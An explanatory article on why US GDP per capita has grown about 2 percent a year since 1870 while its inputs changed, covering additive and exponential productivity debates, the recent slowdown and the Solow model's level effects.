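# Why growth in GDP per capita has stayed steady while its inputs changed

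## What is the 2 percent trend, and what has changed beneath it?

Economists usually measure economic growth by the rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. To study living standards, they use GDP per capita, which is GDP corrected for inflation and divided by the population. In the United States, GDP per capita has grown by about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870. Over the same period, most American workers left farming, years of schooling nearly doubled, families became smaller, and research grew from a marginal activity into a sizeable part of the economy. A central question in the economics of growth is why the average growth rate stayed steady despite these changes.

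A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises from one year to the next. Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a base that includes the gains of earlier years. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate number of years a quantity takes to double. At 2 percent a year, average income doubles in about 35 years and quadruples over a 70-year lifetime. At 1 percent, it would only double over that lifetime.

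On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal sums of money, compound growth looks almost flat for decades and then shoots upward. Economists therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal heights stand for equal ratios, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. Growth at a constant percentage rate becomes a straight line on this scale, and faster growth makes the line steeper. The blog Conversable Economist describes American GDP per capita as sometimes a little above the straight 2 percent line and sometimes a little below.

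### The American record

The standard account is *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. US GDP per capita rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is nearly a 17-fold increase in 144 years, about what growth of 2 percent a year would produce. Average growth over shorter periods varies more than this long-run trend suggests. Most of the periods below run from one business-cycle peak to another, so that a recession at either end does not distort the average.

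| Period | Average growth of US GDP per capita (percent a year) | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 | 34 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 | 40 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 | 31 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 | 28 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 | 38 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 | 27 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 | 41 |

If income had kept growing at its pre-1929 rate, it would have multiplied 3.9 times between 1929 and 2007. It actually multiplied 5.6 times. Growth has therefore been steady only in a fairly loose sense. It has run as low as roughly 1.7 percent and as high as roughly 2.6 percent for years at a stretch, and so far it has always come back towards 2. The largest departure was the Great Depression, when GDP per capita fell by nearly 20 percent in four years. Yet by 1939 the economy was already passing its earlier peak, and Jones finds that a decade later it was growing as before.

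The record since 2007 has not broken the pattern in any obvious way, although a modest change of slope is hard to see on a chart that covers 150 years. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, redrew the chart with newer data and found that the 2 percent line still fitted remarkably well, and Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, kept the same line. The pandemic shows up as a fall of 2.6 percent in 2020 and a rebound of 5.8 percent in 2021. After that the annual figures in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, are 1.9, 2.0 and 1.9 percent for 2022, 2023 and 2024. World Bank data, which the bank republishes as FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, put the 2025 level at about $67,900 in constant dollars, 1.6 percent above 2024. (The base year differs from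 that of Jones's 2016 chart, so the dollar levels do not compare directly.)

According to FRED, GDP per capita in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier, but that figure predates a revision. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, raised its estimate of total GDP growth in the quarter from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. An annual rate is roughly four times the growth of the quarter itself, so the revision adds only about 0.2 points to the yearly comparison. That brings growth in GDP per capita over the year to about 2.0 percent, though one strong quarter is very little evidence about the trend.

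GDP per capita is an average, so it can grow steadily while most people's incomes do not. By Jones's estimate, growth for the bottom 99.9 percent of Americans slowed from 2.3 percent a year in 1950–1980 to 1.8 percent in 1980–2007, while for the top 0.1 percent it rose from 0.7 to nearly 6.9 percent. The 2 percent trend is also recent, and growth accelerated before reaching it. In Western Europe and the United States combined, income per person roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then grew by 1.24 percent a year until 1900 and by 1.94 percent a year from 1900 to 2006. For the United States alone, the blog Nintil gives averages of 1.76 percent a year since 1800 and 1.95 percent since 1870, which implies about 1.4 percent between 1800 and 1870.

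### Britain, Japan and the frontier

Britain industrialised first and is the natural comparison, but its early record is quite uncertain. Most long-run comparisons draw on the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes that continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* presents its figures adjusted for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. Such adjustments are hard to make across two centuries, and freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), which charts growth since 1900 from the same database, warns of this difficulty.

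In Maddison's original estimates, the United States overtook Britain only in the early twentieth century. In 2003, Marianne Ward and John Devereux used different price benchmarks to argue that the United States already led in the 1870s, but Stephen Broadberry disputed their conclusion (Our World in Data, 2025). The Maddison Project has since adjusted its series to fit benchmarks for 1872 and 1910. According to Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, the adjusted series puts the two countries at about the same level until around 1870, after which the United States pulled away. Estimated British growth between 1800 and 1870 therefore depends heavily on which version of the series is used.

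Britain lost ground to the United States after 1870, and in recent decades GDP per capita in the large economies of Western Europe has stayed at about 75 percent of the American level. If the revised starting point of parity is right, a fall to 75 percent over 140 years means that Britain grew only about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the United States, at a rate not far below 2 percent. If Britain began well ahead, as Maddison first thought, the growth gap was larger. Differences in working time account for part of the remaining difference in income. Jones cites work by Edward Prescott which found that output per hour in Western Europe is much closer to the American figure than output per person.

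Japan's growth was far from a steady 2 percent. It accelerated sharply after the Second World War, raising GDP per capita to 85 percent of the American level by 1995, but then fell below the American rate, and Japan slipped back to about 75 percent. China's GDP per capita was less than half of Ghana's in 1950 but has grown very fast since 1978. Argentina and South Africa fell behind over long periods.

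Such cases fit a distinction between frontier economies and the rest. A frontier economy is near the highest level of technology and income, so it must grow more through new ideas than by copying. A country far behind can grow much faster than 2 percent for decades by adopting existing methods, but its growth slows as fewer methods remain to copy. Steady growth occurs mainly in frontier economies, above all the United States. This partly reflects selection, because economists chose the United States to represent the frontier after it had been the richest large economy for most of the last century, and a country whose growth had faltered badly would not have held that place. The long American trend is also a single history, which makes it weak evidence for any law.

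### What changed

An input is anything used in production or invention, such as workers, hours, schooling, machines and researchers. The inputs have not all grown at constant rates since 1870, so the constant growth rate of output needs explaining.

The largest shift in employment was out of farming. About two in three American workers were in agriculture in 1840, but only 2.4 percent were in 2000. In Japan, the share was 85 percent around 1870. Manufacturing took in many of these workers at first, but services later overtook it, with health and education among the fastest-growing. Health care grew from 5 percent of American GDP in 1960 to 17 percent in the years before 2016. The typical job today has almost nothing in common with the typical job in 1870, so economists simplify heavily when they model both with a single production process.

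People also work less, though the decline is uneven. Jones reports that the average American worker put in 1,909 hours in 1950 and 1,704 in 2011, a fall of 11 percent. In France, hours fell from 2,159 to 1,476, almost a third. Men's weekly hours of paid work dropped sharply between 1900 and 1980 and then levelled off. Their unpaid work at home rose from 4 hours a week in 1900 to more than 16 in 2005, so their leisure increased by less than their paid work fell.

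Women's paid work moved in the opposite direction, and the kinds of work open to them changed too. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2008. Jones notes that Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but private employers would hire her only as a legal secretary. Invention has opened to women more slowly. They were 4 percent of American inventors on patents in 1976 and 12 percent in 2020, according to figures Jones takes from work by Brouillette.

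Americans born in 1880 received just over 7 years of schooling on average, and those born in 1950 received 13. This increase raised the average worker's schooling from 9 years in 1940 to 12 in 1980. Schooling then rose more slowly for later cohorts and nearly stopped rising for the latest ones. The slowdown affects the workforce only gradually, as older workers retire. College-educated workers supplied less than 20 percent of all hours worked in 1963 and more than half in 2012.

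Research is harder to count. National accounts include investment in "intellectual property products", which covers research and development (R&D), software, and entertainment such as films and music. This investment grew from less than 1 percent of GDP in 1929 to more than 6 percent in recent years. The share of the population employed as researchers has also risen, both in the United States and across the rich countries of the OECD. The number of American researchers grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2002 to 2014. But official figures miss a good deal of research. About 70 percent of recorded R&D is in manufacturing, and Jones points out that Walmart and Goldman Sachs report none, although both plainly develop new ways of doing business. Some of the measured increase may come from better recording of work that firms already did.

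Population growth slowed throughout. Americans had about 55 births a year per 1,000 people in 1800 and have had fewer than 15 in recent years. Nintil puts average population growth at 1.47 percent a year over the long run and notes that the rate has fallen by about half. In high-income countries as a group, women now have 1.7 children on average, but a population needs slightly more than two per woman to stay stable without immigration.

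Among these changes, more schooling and more women in paid work raise output per person, while shorter hours lower it. The changes also happened at different times. Men's hours were already falling in 1900, schooling rose most steadily for people born before 1950, and software became a large item of investment only in the last few decades.

### What stayed constant, and how economists describe production

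Some ratios did hold still. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor set out six regularities that he called "stylized facts", meaning broad patterns that hold over long periods though not in every year:

- output per worker grows at a roughly constant rate;
- capital per worker (capital being machines, buildings and other equipment) also grows at a roughly constant rate;
- the ratio of capital to output is roughly constant;
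- the rate of return on investment is roughly constant;
- labour and capital each receive a roughly constant share of national income;
- growth rates differ considerably between countries, from about 2 to 5 percent a year.

The US capital-output ratio has stayed at about three, meaning that the stock of physical capital, including public capital and housing, is worth about three years of GDP. This is surprising because the price of equipment relative to other goods has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1960, while the share of GDP that Americans spend on equipment has hardly changed.

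Income shares have been less stable. Labour received an average of 65.8 percent of income in American private business between 1948 and 2000, but 61.3 percent by 2012, with capital receiving the rest. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a similar decline in many other countries, in some perhaps beginning before 2000. Jones leaves the cause open. The Great Recession may have exaggerated a temporary movement, and other economists point to depreciation, housing or the treatment of intellectual property. Even in the decades when labour's overall share was stable, its share was rising strongly in some industries and falling strongly in others. This is a reason to be careful with any theory that treats the overall stability as a fixed feature of technology.

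To connect inputs with output, economists use a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. The most common version is

Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, and H is labour adjusted for skill, so that an hour from a better-educated worker counts for more. The exponent α lies between zero and one and measures how strongly output responds to capital. Under competition it equals capital's share of income, which for the United States between 1948 and 2000 means about one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only about 27 percent, and the next doubling adds another 27 percent at twice the cost in machines. Nintil illustrates the point with people who gather wood by hand and then get axes. Output jumps, but once everyone has an axe, further axes add nothing.

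The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by measured labour and capital. A 1 percent rise in A yields 1 percent more output from the same workers and machines. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as what is left over after measuring the other terms, which is why Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". It includes new technology, better management and a better match of people to jobs, along with any errors in measuring the other terms. Jones splits it into the stock of ideas and everything else. TFP accounts for most of the long-run growth in American output per hour, so the steadiness of the trend depends largely on the term that economists understand least. TFP growth in American private business slowed from 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent between 2003 and 2022, which puts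 Kaldor's first regularity in some doubt too.

Each of the historical changes affects a term in the formula. Schooling, hours and women's employment change H; cheaper equipment changes K; research and the opening of the professions change A. But the formula doesn't explain why changes in such different terms, at different times, should add up to growth of about 2 percent a year for a century and a half.

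Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, posed the puzzle in a form that many later writers have adopted. In a passage that Nintil quotes, he calls the logarithm of American GDP over some 150 years "very weirdly smooth", asks what determines its slope, and wonders whether to conclude that "almost nothing will affect the economy over the long run". Collison was writing about total GDP, which also includes population growth. The puzzle is probably harder for GDP per capita, since fertility and lifespans partly explain why a population grows smoothly. He also saw the objection that growth differs greatly between countries, over decades as well as from year to year. Argentina fell behind while Japan caught up, so something clearly affects where a country stands relative to the frontier. The American data alone cannot show whether anything comparable can change the growth rate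 of the frontier itself.

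## Can growth be slowing while the curve still looks exponential?

The growth rate of a frontier economy can change substantially before anyone would notice it on a logarithmic chart. Suppose growth in GDP per capita fell evenly from 2.2 percent a year to 1.8 percent over 150 years. Income would rise about twentyfold, the same as at a steady 2 percent. Around the middle of the period, when the gap was widest, income would be about 7.5 percent above the straight line joining the end points. On a chart ten centimetres tall that just fits the whole rise, that gap would be a quarter of a centimetre. Yet the time income takes to double would have lengthened from 32 years to 39.

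The size of the bend is roughly the fall in the growth rate times the number of years, divided by eight. Even a fall of a full percentage point, from 2.5 to 1.5 percent, would lift the middle of the path only about 20 percent above the line. Slumps such as the Great Depression have pushed income far from the line within a few years, and swings that large can hide a slow bend.

Nintil shows the same thing with an artificial series. It starts from a pure exponential curve, adds random noise, two S-shaped rises and two temporary humps, and raises the growth rate by a tenth from 1950. A plain exponential still fits the result. In real data, the growth rate of the American population has halved, but on a logarithmic chart the line looks straight or even seems to bend upwards. Some of the smoothness that puzzled Collison therefore comes from the way economists plot the data.

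Statistical fit is not much better than the eye at showing whether growth is slowing. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic curve to 130 years of American GDP per capita. The quadratic curve, whose growth rate falls in the long run, fitted very slightly better, but both fitted well. By the end of the period the exponential curve was off by about $8,000, or 13 percent, an error that looks minor on a logarithmic scale. Philippon concluded that growth models need a harder test, in which each must forecast years that were not used to fit it.

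### Growth by constant amounts

Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, a university teaching note, distinguishes exponential growth from arithmetic growth, in which a quantity rises by the same amount each year. Groth takes the exponential kind to describe industrialised economies quite well. Philippon argues that total factor productivity (TFP) follows the arithmetic kind, which he calls additive. If A is TFP today, the two models forecast its level τ years ahead as

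exponential: A × (1 + g)^τ

additive: A + b × τ

where g is a constant growth rate and b a constant yearly increment.

Philippon's main data come from Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat and cover 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. For the United States he also uses John Fernald's series on the business sector since the Second World War. In his simplest test, he fitted an additive model and an exponential model to American total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983, then used each to forecast 1984 to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close to the actual path, while the exponential one rose far above it. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the yearly increment was about 0.0245 and showed no tendency to shrink, so by the additive standard American TFP growth did not slow.

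When a quantity rises by the same amount each year, its growth rate falls, because that amount is a smaller share of a larger total. The table shows an index that starts at 1 and rises by 0.025 a year, and what happens to output per hour if capital accounts for one third of income.

| | Start | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP index | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TFP growth (percent a year) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
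| Output per hour, index | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Growth of output per hour (percent a year) | 3.75 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Yearly gain in output per hour (index points) | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.059 |

Output per hour rises by ever larger steps because firms add capital when TFP rises. An extra machine then earns more, so firms add machines until the return falls back to its usual level. In the standard production function, this makes output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP and α is capital's share. With a share of one third, the exponent is 1.5. TFP can therefore follow a straight line on an ordinary chart while output per hour, and with it GDP per capita, curves upwards much like an exponential. The growth rates of TFP and output per hour still decline towards zero in that case.

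Philippon then repeated the comparison, updating each model's forecasts every year and giving recent data more weight so that the trend could change over time. For the United States since 1890, the exponential model's forecast errors were about 25 percent larger than the additive model's at ten years and more than 40 percent larger at twenty. The additive model also did better in each of the 23 countries. Taiwan's TFP rose roughly fivefold between 1955 and 2017, following a nearly straight line.

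The size of the yearly increments has changed over time. In the American data, a statistical test finds one break, around 1933. TFP, now set to 1 in 1890, rose by 0.017 a year before the break and by 0.057 a year after it. Philippon links the break to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which came into large-scale use decades after their invention. For earlier centuries he uses British data, where he has to infer productivity from GDP per capita, and finds one break between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. Relative to the level of TFP at the time, the yearly increment was 0.35 percent after the seventeenth-century break, 0.82 percent after 1830 and 3.26 percent after 1930.

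A few such breaks can make a series of straight segments resemble an exponential curve. With Philippon's two American increments, TFP growth falls from 1.7 to 1.0 percent between 1890 and 1933, jumps to 3.3 percent and then falls to about 0.9 percent by 2019. Over the whole period, growth in output per hour averages about 2.2 percent a year, close to the familiar trend. But on a logarithmic chart, output per hour around 1970 would be almost 30 percent above a straight line. If GDP per capita has followed its own line more closely, changes in hours and employment must have offset part of that gap.

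Philippon also argues for additive growth with a thought experiment in which the productivity boom of the 1930s came twenty years earlier. If growth were exponential, the head start would have compounded, and American output per hour would now be about twice as high. Under additive growth, GDP would be about 15 percent higher. He finds the doubling implausible, but a defender of exponential growth could accept it. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, raises a difficulty for the additive account. If technologies that transform the whole economy cause the breaks, computers should have caused one, but the American series has no clear break after the 1930s.

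### How strong is the case for constant increments?

Jenner and Wheeler (2023), two economists at the New South Wales Treasury, tried to reproduce the result for Australia in *Trends in productivity*. They found that the additive model also forecast Australian TFP much better than the exponential model, although its forecasts were still slightly too high. When they repeated the exercise from a range of starting years, the typical error 25 years ahead was 0.54 index points for the exponential model and 0.07 for the additive one.

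To give the exponential model a better chance, they also tested a version in which American growth changes once, in the 1960s. By the end of the period, the plain exponential forecast was 27 percent too high, the version with a break was 13 percent too low, and the additive forecast was within 2 percent. The version with a break was less accurate than the additive forecast even though they had used hindsight to help it, choosing the date of the break from the whole post-war series. However, the test favored the additive model because it covered only the years after the break of the 1930s, and an additive forecast made in 1930 would have been badly wrong.

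The international evidence raises a more basic problem. Philippon compares average yearly increments before and after 1990, expressed as a percentage of American TFP in 1947:

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |

In Japan and the euro area, the increments to TFP fell by more than half, so they were not constant. The additive model still beat the exponential one in Japan, because a model that extrapolates constant percentage growth overshoots whenever growth slows, whatever the reason. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that the growth rate of TFP has fallen, but much weaker evidence that TFP rises by equal amounts.

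Whether growth comes in constant increments also depends on the choice of measure. Squaring a series with constant increments makes the increments unequal, but a series that grows at a constant percentage rate still does so after squaring. In the American data, the increments are constant if gains from better education count as part of TFP. When Fernald's adjustment for education removes those gains, the increments shrink a little over time, although the trend is statistically weak. Philippon accepts that growth could fall below his forecast if the twentieth century's gains in education cannot be repeated.

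The sharpest criticism came from *Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed data are under one model than under another. For American TFP since 1954, the ratio was about 50 in favour of additive growth. But the yearly swings in TFP growth have also shrunk since then, and an additive model allows for this automatically, because a shock of a given size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. When both models allowed the swings to shrink over time, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who began with even odds would then give additive growth a probability of only 61 percent. On British data going back to the thirteenth century, an exponential model with breaks at Philippon's dates did far better than the additive one, although the post warns against trusting the exact figure.

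In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) later ran a fuller test. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of Stanford.) They gave the additive model a starting probability of only 10 percent. For each year, they used only the TFP figures up to that date to calculate how probable each model made the level that US TFP reached ten years later. They then raised the probability of the model that had done better. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, because early growth was too slow for the two curves to separate and neither model predicted the acceleration of the 1930s. The additive model's probability climbed from the 1970s and was close to 100 percent by 2022. It reached the same level when they let the size of the yearly shocks change at three dates, which partly answers the LessWrong objection.

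The data still don't support near-certainty. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years overlap by nine years, so seven decades of post-war data contain only about seven separate trials. The authors count each piece of evidence at a quarter of its face value, which partly corrects for the overlap. They also concede that they could not reject a model in which TFP curves upwards more gently than an exponential. Commenters on the LessWrong post had also asked why a straight line should be the only alternative to an exponential. The additive model did better in most countries outside the United States, but the result for China was ambiguous. In the abstract of the NBER version, Jones and colleagues claim "strong evidence" only for the United States.

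### Constant dollar gains in income

A bolder claim is that GDP per capita itself rises by a constant amount each year. Ivan Kitov, a researcher at a Russian geophysics institute, proposed this in 2006, and *Real GDP per capita* (Kitov and Kitov, 2021) retested it on data to 2018. In their model, the growth rate is a fixed dollar increment divided by current GDP per capita, plus a smaller term for changes in the number of people of a particular age. The average US increment since 1960 is $643 a year, which was 3.6 percent of GDP per capita in 1960 and 1.2 percent in 2018.

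Their own income levels allow a simple check. The last two columns below follow from the first.

| Period | US GDP per capita at start (2011 dollars) | Average yearly gain (dollars) | Average growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 18,057 | 590 | 2.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 23,958 | 565 | 2.1 |
| 1980–1990 | 29,611 | 737 | 2.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 36,982 | 890 | 2.2 |
| 2000–2010 | 45,886 | 338 | 0.7 |
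| 2010–2018 | 49,267 | 758 | 1.5 |

Between 1970 and 2000 the yearly gain in GDP per capita rose by more than half while the growth rate hardly changed, as it would under constant percentage growth. The case for constant yearly gains therefore depends heavily on the weak decade after 2000. Kitov and Kitov also leave 1930 to 1960 out of their chart as a period of transition, though the pace changed most in those years. They openly discuss problems with their data. British GDP per capita, for example, grew either 3.0-fold or 3.5-fold after 1955 depending on the source, a large enough difference to hide or create a trend in the yearly gains.

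Kitov's claim is also hard to reconcile with Philippon's. If TFP rises by equal steps and capital follows, output per hour must rise by increasingly large steps. GDP per capita could then rise by equal steps only if people worked steadily fewer hours. Philippon's version is better supported because it has passed forecasting tests in many countries.

### The American slowdown

The weak decade in the table is part of a wider slowdown that economists were debating before Philippon wrote. Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, wrote a book about it. In *Fully Grown*, a talk based on the book, Vollrath (2021) put growth in American GDP per capita at 2.25 percent a year in the twentieth century and 1 percent in the twenty-first. Open Letters Review's *Fully Grown by Dietrich Vollrath* gives the exact periods as 1950–2000 and 2000–2016. The second period begins near the top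 of a boom and includes the deepest recession since the 1930s, so its average is probably lower than the underlying trend.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes the slowdown mainly to technology. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, the car, running water and modern medicine changed life in ways that could happen only once, and that computing and the internet have affected a narrower part of the economy. He therefore sees the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century as an exception.

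In Vollrath's preferred breakdown, which Clancy sets out in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, causes other than technology account for the entire 1.25-percentage-point slowdown in growth. Slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers and their skills relative to the population, accounts for 0.80 points. The shift of spending towards services accounts for 0.20, less movement of workers and firms to more productive uses for 0.15, and lower geographic mobility for 0.10.

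The largest item reflects the age structure of the population. In LSE's *Slow economic growth is a sign of success* (2020), Vollrath describes the baby boom as a single wave of workers who were better educated than their parents and who raised the share of the population in work. He estimates that the wave made growth around 1990 about 1.25 percentage points faster than just after the Second World War. Growth then fell as the wave passed. If that is right, the steady rate of the late twentieth century depended on a temporary boost.

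The explanation is less complete for productivity within industries. More than a third of American output comes from sectors, such as health care, where productivity has fallen since 2000. Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* finds Vollrath "less convincing" on why. He is also not much more hopeful than Gordon about technology. According to strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth*, both doubt that self-driving cars or 3D printing will raise growth as much as the car and the telephone did, and Vollrath expects demographics to slow growth for several more decades.

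Philippon argues that American TFP has kept rising by its usual increment, and that economists see a slowdown only because they expected constant percentage growth. Extending his post-war trend to 2026 gives TFP growth of about 0.8 percent a year and growth in output per hour of about 1.2 percent. GDP per capita has recently grown faster, at between 1.6 and 2 percent a year, but it also depends on how many people work and for how long, and a few years are far too short a test. Kitov's figures imply that American income growth typically varies by nearly two percentage points from one year to the next, so it would take more than twenty years of data to tell an average of 2 percent from one of 1.2 percent with much confidence.

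### Constant, slowing or in distinct periods?

The growth rate may have been constant, with wars and slumps causing only temporary departures. It may also have fallen gradually, or differed between distinct periods.

American TFP growth has fairly clearly not been constant since the war. In Fernald's series, the growth rate falls by an average of 0.026 percentage points a year, from around 2 percent in the early 1950s to 0.5 percent after 2010, and chance alone would rarely produce a trend that steep. It is much harder to tell from the data whether the decline was gradual or sudden. When Jones and colleagues fitted an exponential model with two breaks, growth stepped up around the 1940s and down around the 1960s. Their additive model needs only one break, in the 1930s, which makes it simpler and improves its forecasts, but simplicity is a modest advantage when the record contains so few breaks.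 Jenner and Wheeler also mention the possibility of long waves of innovation and stagnation, which neither model would fit.

For GDP per capita over 150 years, it is hard to tell even whether growth has been constant. Philippon puts the yearly variation in TFP growth at 4.9 percentage points before the Second World War and 1.5 points after it. If growth in GDP per capita varies about as much, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.6 points between average growth in the first 75 years and in the last 75. A gradual decline in growth from 2.2 to 1.8 percent would make the two halves differ by only 0.2 points, and the difference would have to exceed about 1.2 points to stand out. This calculation treats each year's shock as permanent. If income reliably returns to its old path after a slump, as it did after the Depression, a gradual change in growth would be easier to detect.

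The choice of model makes a large difference to forecasts. Using data up to 2020, Philippon projected American GDP in 2060, assuming a constant population. The exponential model gives a doubling, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times the 2020 level. The additive model gives 1.59 times that level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76, if no new break occurs. From the historical record, he estimates the chance of a break at 0.5 to 1 percent a year, or 18 to 33 percent over the forty years.

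## Why do most changes in inputs leave the long-run growth rate alone?

Whether American growth has been constant or has slowed a little, it has changed much less than the inputs behind it. The simplest explanation is that most changes in inputs raise or lower income without altering its long-run growth rate. Robert Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, called these "level effects" and used "growth effects" for changes that permanently alter the growth rate.

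On a logarithmic chart, an economy growing at a constant rate follows a straight line. A favourable level effect steepens the line for some years, after which it runs parallel to its old course, a fixed distance above it. After a growth effect, the line stays steeper and the gap keeps widening. The two can look alike for a long time. Lucas gives the example of a reform that removes an inefficiency costing 5 percent of output, which he considers enormous. If the gain arrives over ten years, it adds half a percentage point to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. A growth effect can also take a long time to become noticeable. An economy whose growth rises permanently from 2 to 2.1 percent needs about 115 years to gain as much as it would from a single level effect of 12 percent.

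### The Solow model

In the theory that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar developed in the 1930s and 1940s, technology fixed the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. Growth could then be steady only if the saving rate happened to equal that amount of capital multiplied by the growth rate of the labour force. The theory also implied that a country with spare workers could double its growth by doubling its saving. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled finding this recipe implausible, though he no longer remembered exactly why.

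In 1956 Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, kept most of the older theory but let firms vary the amount of capital they use with each worker. In the form that textbooks now use, the model starts from the standard production function, written per worker and without differences in skill:

y = A × k^α

where y is output per worker, k is capital per worker and α, capital's share of income, is again one third. People save a fixed share of output, i, and invest it. Some of that investment replaces capital that wears out, at a rate δ, and some equips new workers, whose number grows at a rate n. Whatever remains raises capital per worker:

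change in k = i × y − (δ + n) × k

Suppose people save 20 percent of output, capital wears out at 5 percent a year and the workforce grows by 1 percent. Investment must then equal 6 percent of the capital stock to keep capital per worker constant. If capital is worth two years of output, saving 20 percent of output adds 10 percent to the stock, so capital per worker grows by 4 percent a year. Output per worker grows only a third as fast, so capital becomes larger relative to output. When capital is worth three and a third years of output, the same saving adds only 6 percent to the stock, and capital and output per worker stop growing. If an economy starts with more capital per worker than this, the amount falls, because saving doesn't cover wear and new workers. The economy settles at the same level from either direction, and this level is called its steady state.

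Saving alone therefore cannot keep income per person growing. Solow added technical progress at a constant rate, which he took as given. Suppose this progress makes each worker 2 percent more productive every year. Investment must now equal 8 percent of the capital stock for capital to keep pace, and the economy settles where capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Output per worker and capital per worker then both grow by 2 percent a year. Economists call this a balanced growth path because every variable grows at a constant rate. It reproduces the steady ratio of capital to output that Kaldor observed.

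### What higher saving does

If g is the growth in output per worker that technical progress produces, the ratio of capital to output on the balanced growth path is

K / Y = i / (n + g + δ)

and output per worker is proportional to this ratio raised to the power α/(1−α), which is one half when α is one third. Now let the saving rate rise from 20 to 25 percent. The ratio of capital to output goes up by a quarter, from 2.5 to about 3.1. The square root of 1.25 is 1.118, so income ends up about 12 percent higher than it would have been.

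| Years after the rise in saving | Income compared with the old path (percent) | Growth of income per person (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 10 | +5.0 | 2.35 |
| 20 | +7.9 | 2.20 |
| 40 | +10.5 | 2.06 |
| Long run | +11.8 | 2.00 |

The gap to the new path closes at a rate of (1−α) × (n + g + δ), here 5.3 percent a year, so half of it closes in about 13 years. Lucas got about 11 years using U.S. figures for 1909 to 1957. Growth then returns to 2 percent because each additional machine adds less output than the one before, while wear rises in proportion to the number of machines. Eventually, all the extra saving goes into maintaining the larger stock. Consumption drops by 6 percent when saving rises and takes about 15 years to return to its old path.

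According to Lucas, Solow's conclusion was startling at the time, and economists still neglected it three decades later. To show how little most policies affect growth, Lucas cites a list that the economist Edward Denison drew up in 1961. Denison estimated that eliminating all crime and rehabilitating all criminals would add at most 0.03 percentage points to annual growth.

### Why shares cannot drive growth for ever

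Saving cannot keep rising forever, because a country cannot save more than all of its output. If saving went from 20 to 100 percent of output, leaving nothing to consume, income in the model would eventually be 2.2 times as high. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would raise income by as much in 41 years.

Most of the other changes in inputs face similar limits. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, points out that the share of time people spend in education and the share of workers in research must both level off eventually. The employed share of the population also has a ceiling. If it rose from 50 to 60 percent and capital kept up, GDP per capita would rise by a fifth, equal to about nine years of normal growth. Falling working hours reduced growth in American output per worker by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 1950 and 2011, but hours cannot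 fall below zero.

Slower population growth is also a level effect in Solow's model, and a favourable one, because fewer new workers need equipment. With the depreciation and technical progress assumed above, halving population growth from 1.5 to 0.75 percent a year raises income by about 5 percent in the long run. (Models in which people are also the source of new ideas give population growth a much larger part.)

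While a share is still rising, however, growth can hold steady above its long-run rate. Jones considers a Solow economy in which the investment rate grows exponentially. With a capital share of one third, an investment rate that rises by 1 percent of itself every year eventually adds half a percentage point to annual growth. At that pace, investment would take 70 years to go from 10 to 20 percent of output. A series of level effects could therefore look like a permanently higher growth rate for most of a lifetime, and growth would begin to fall only when the share stopped rising.

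### What balanced growth requires of technology

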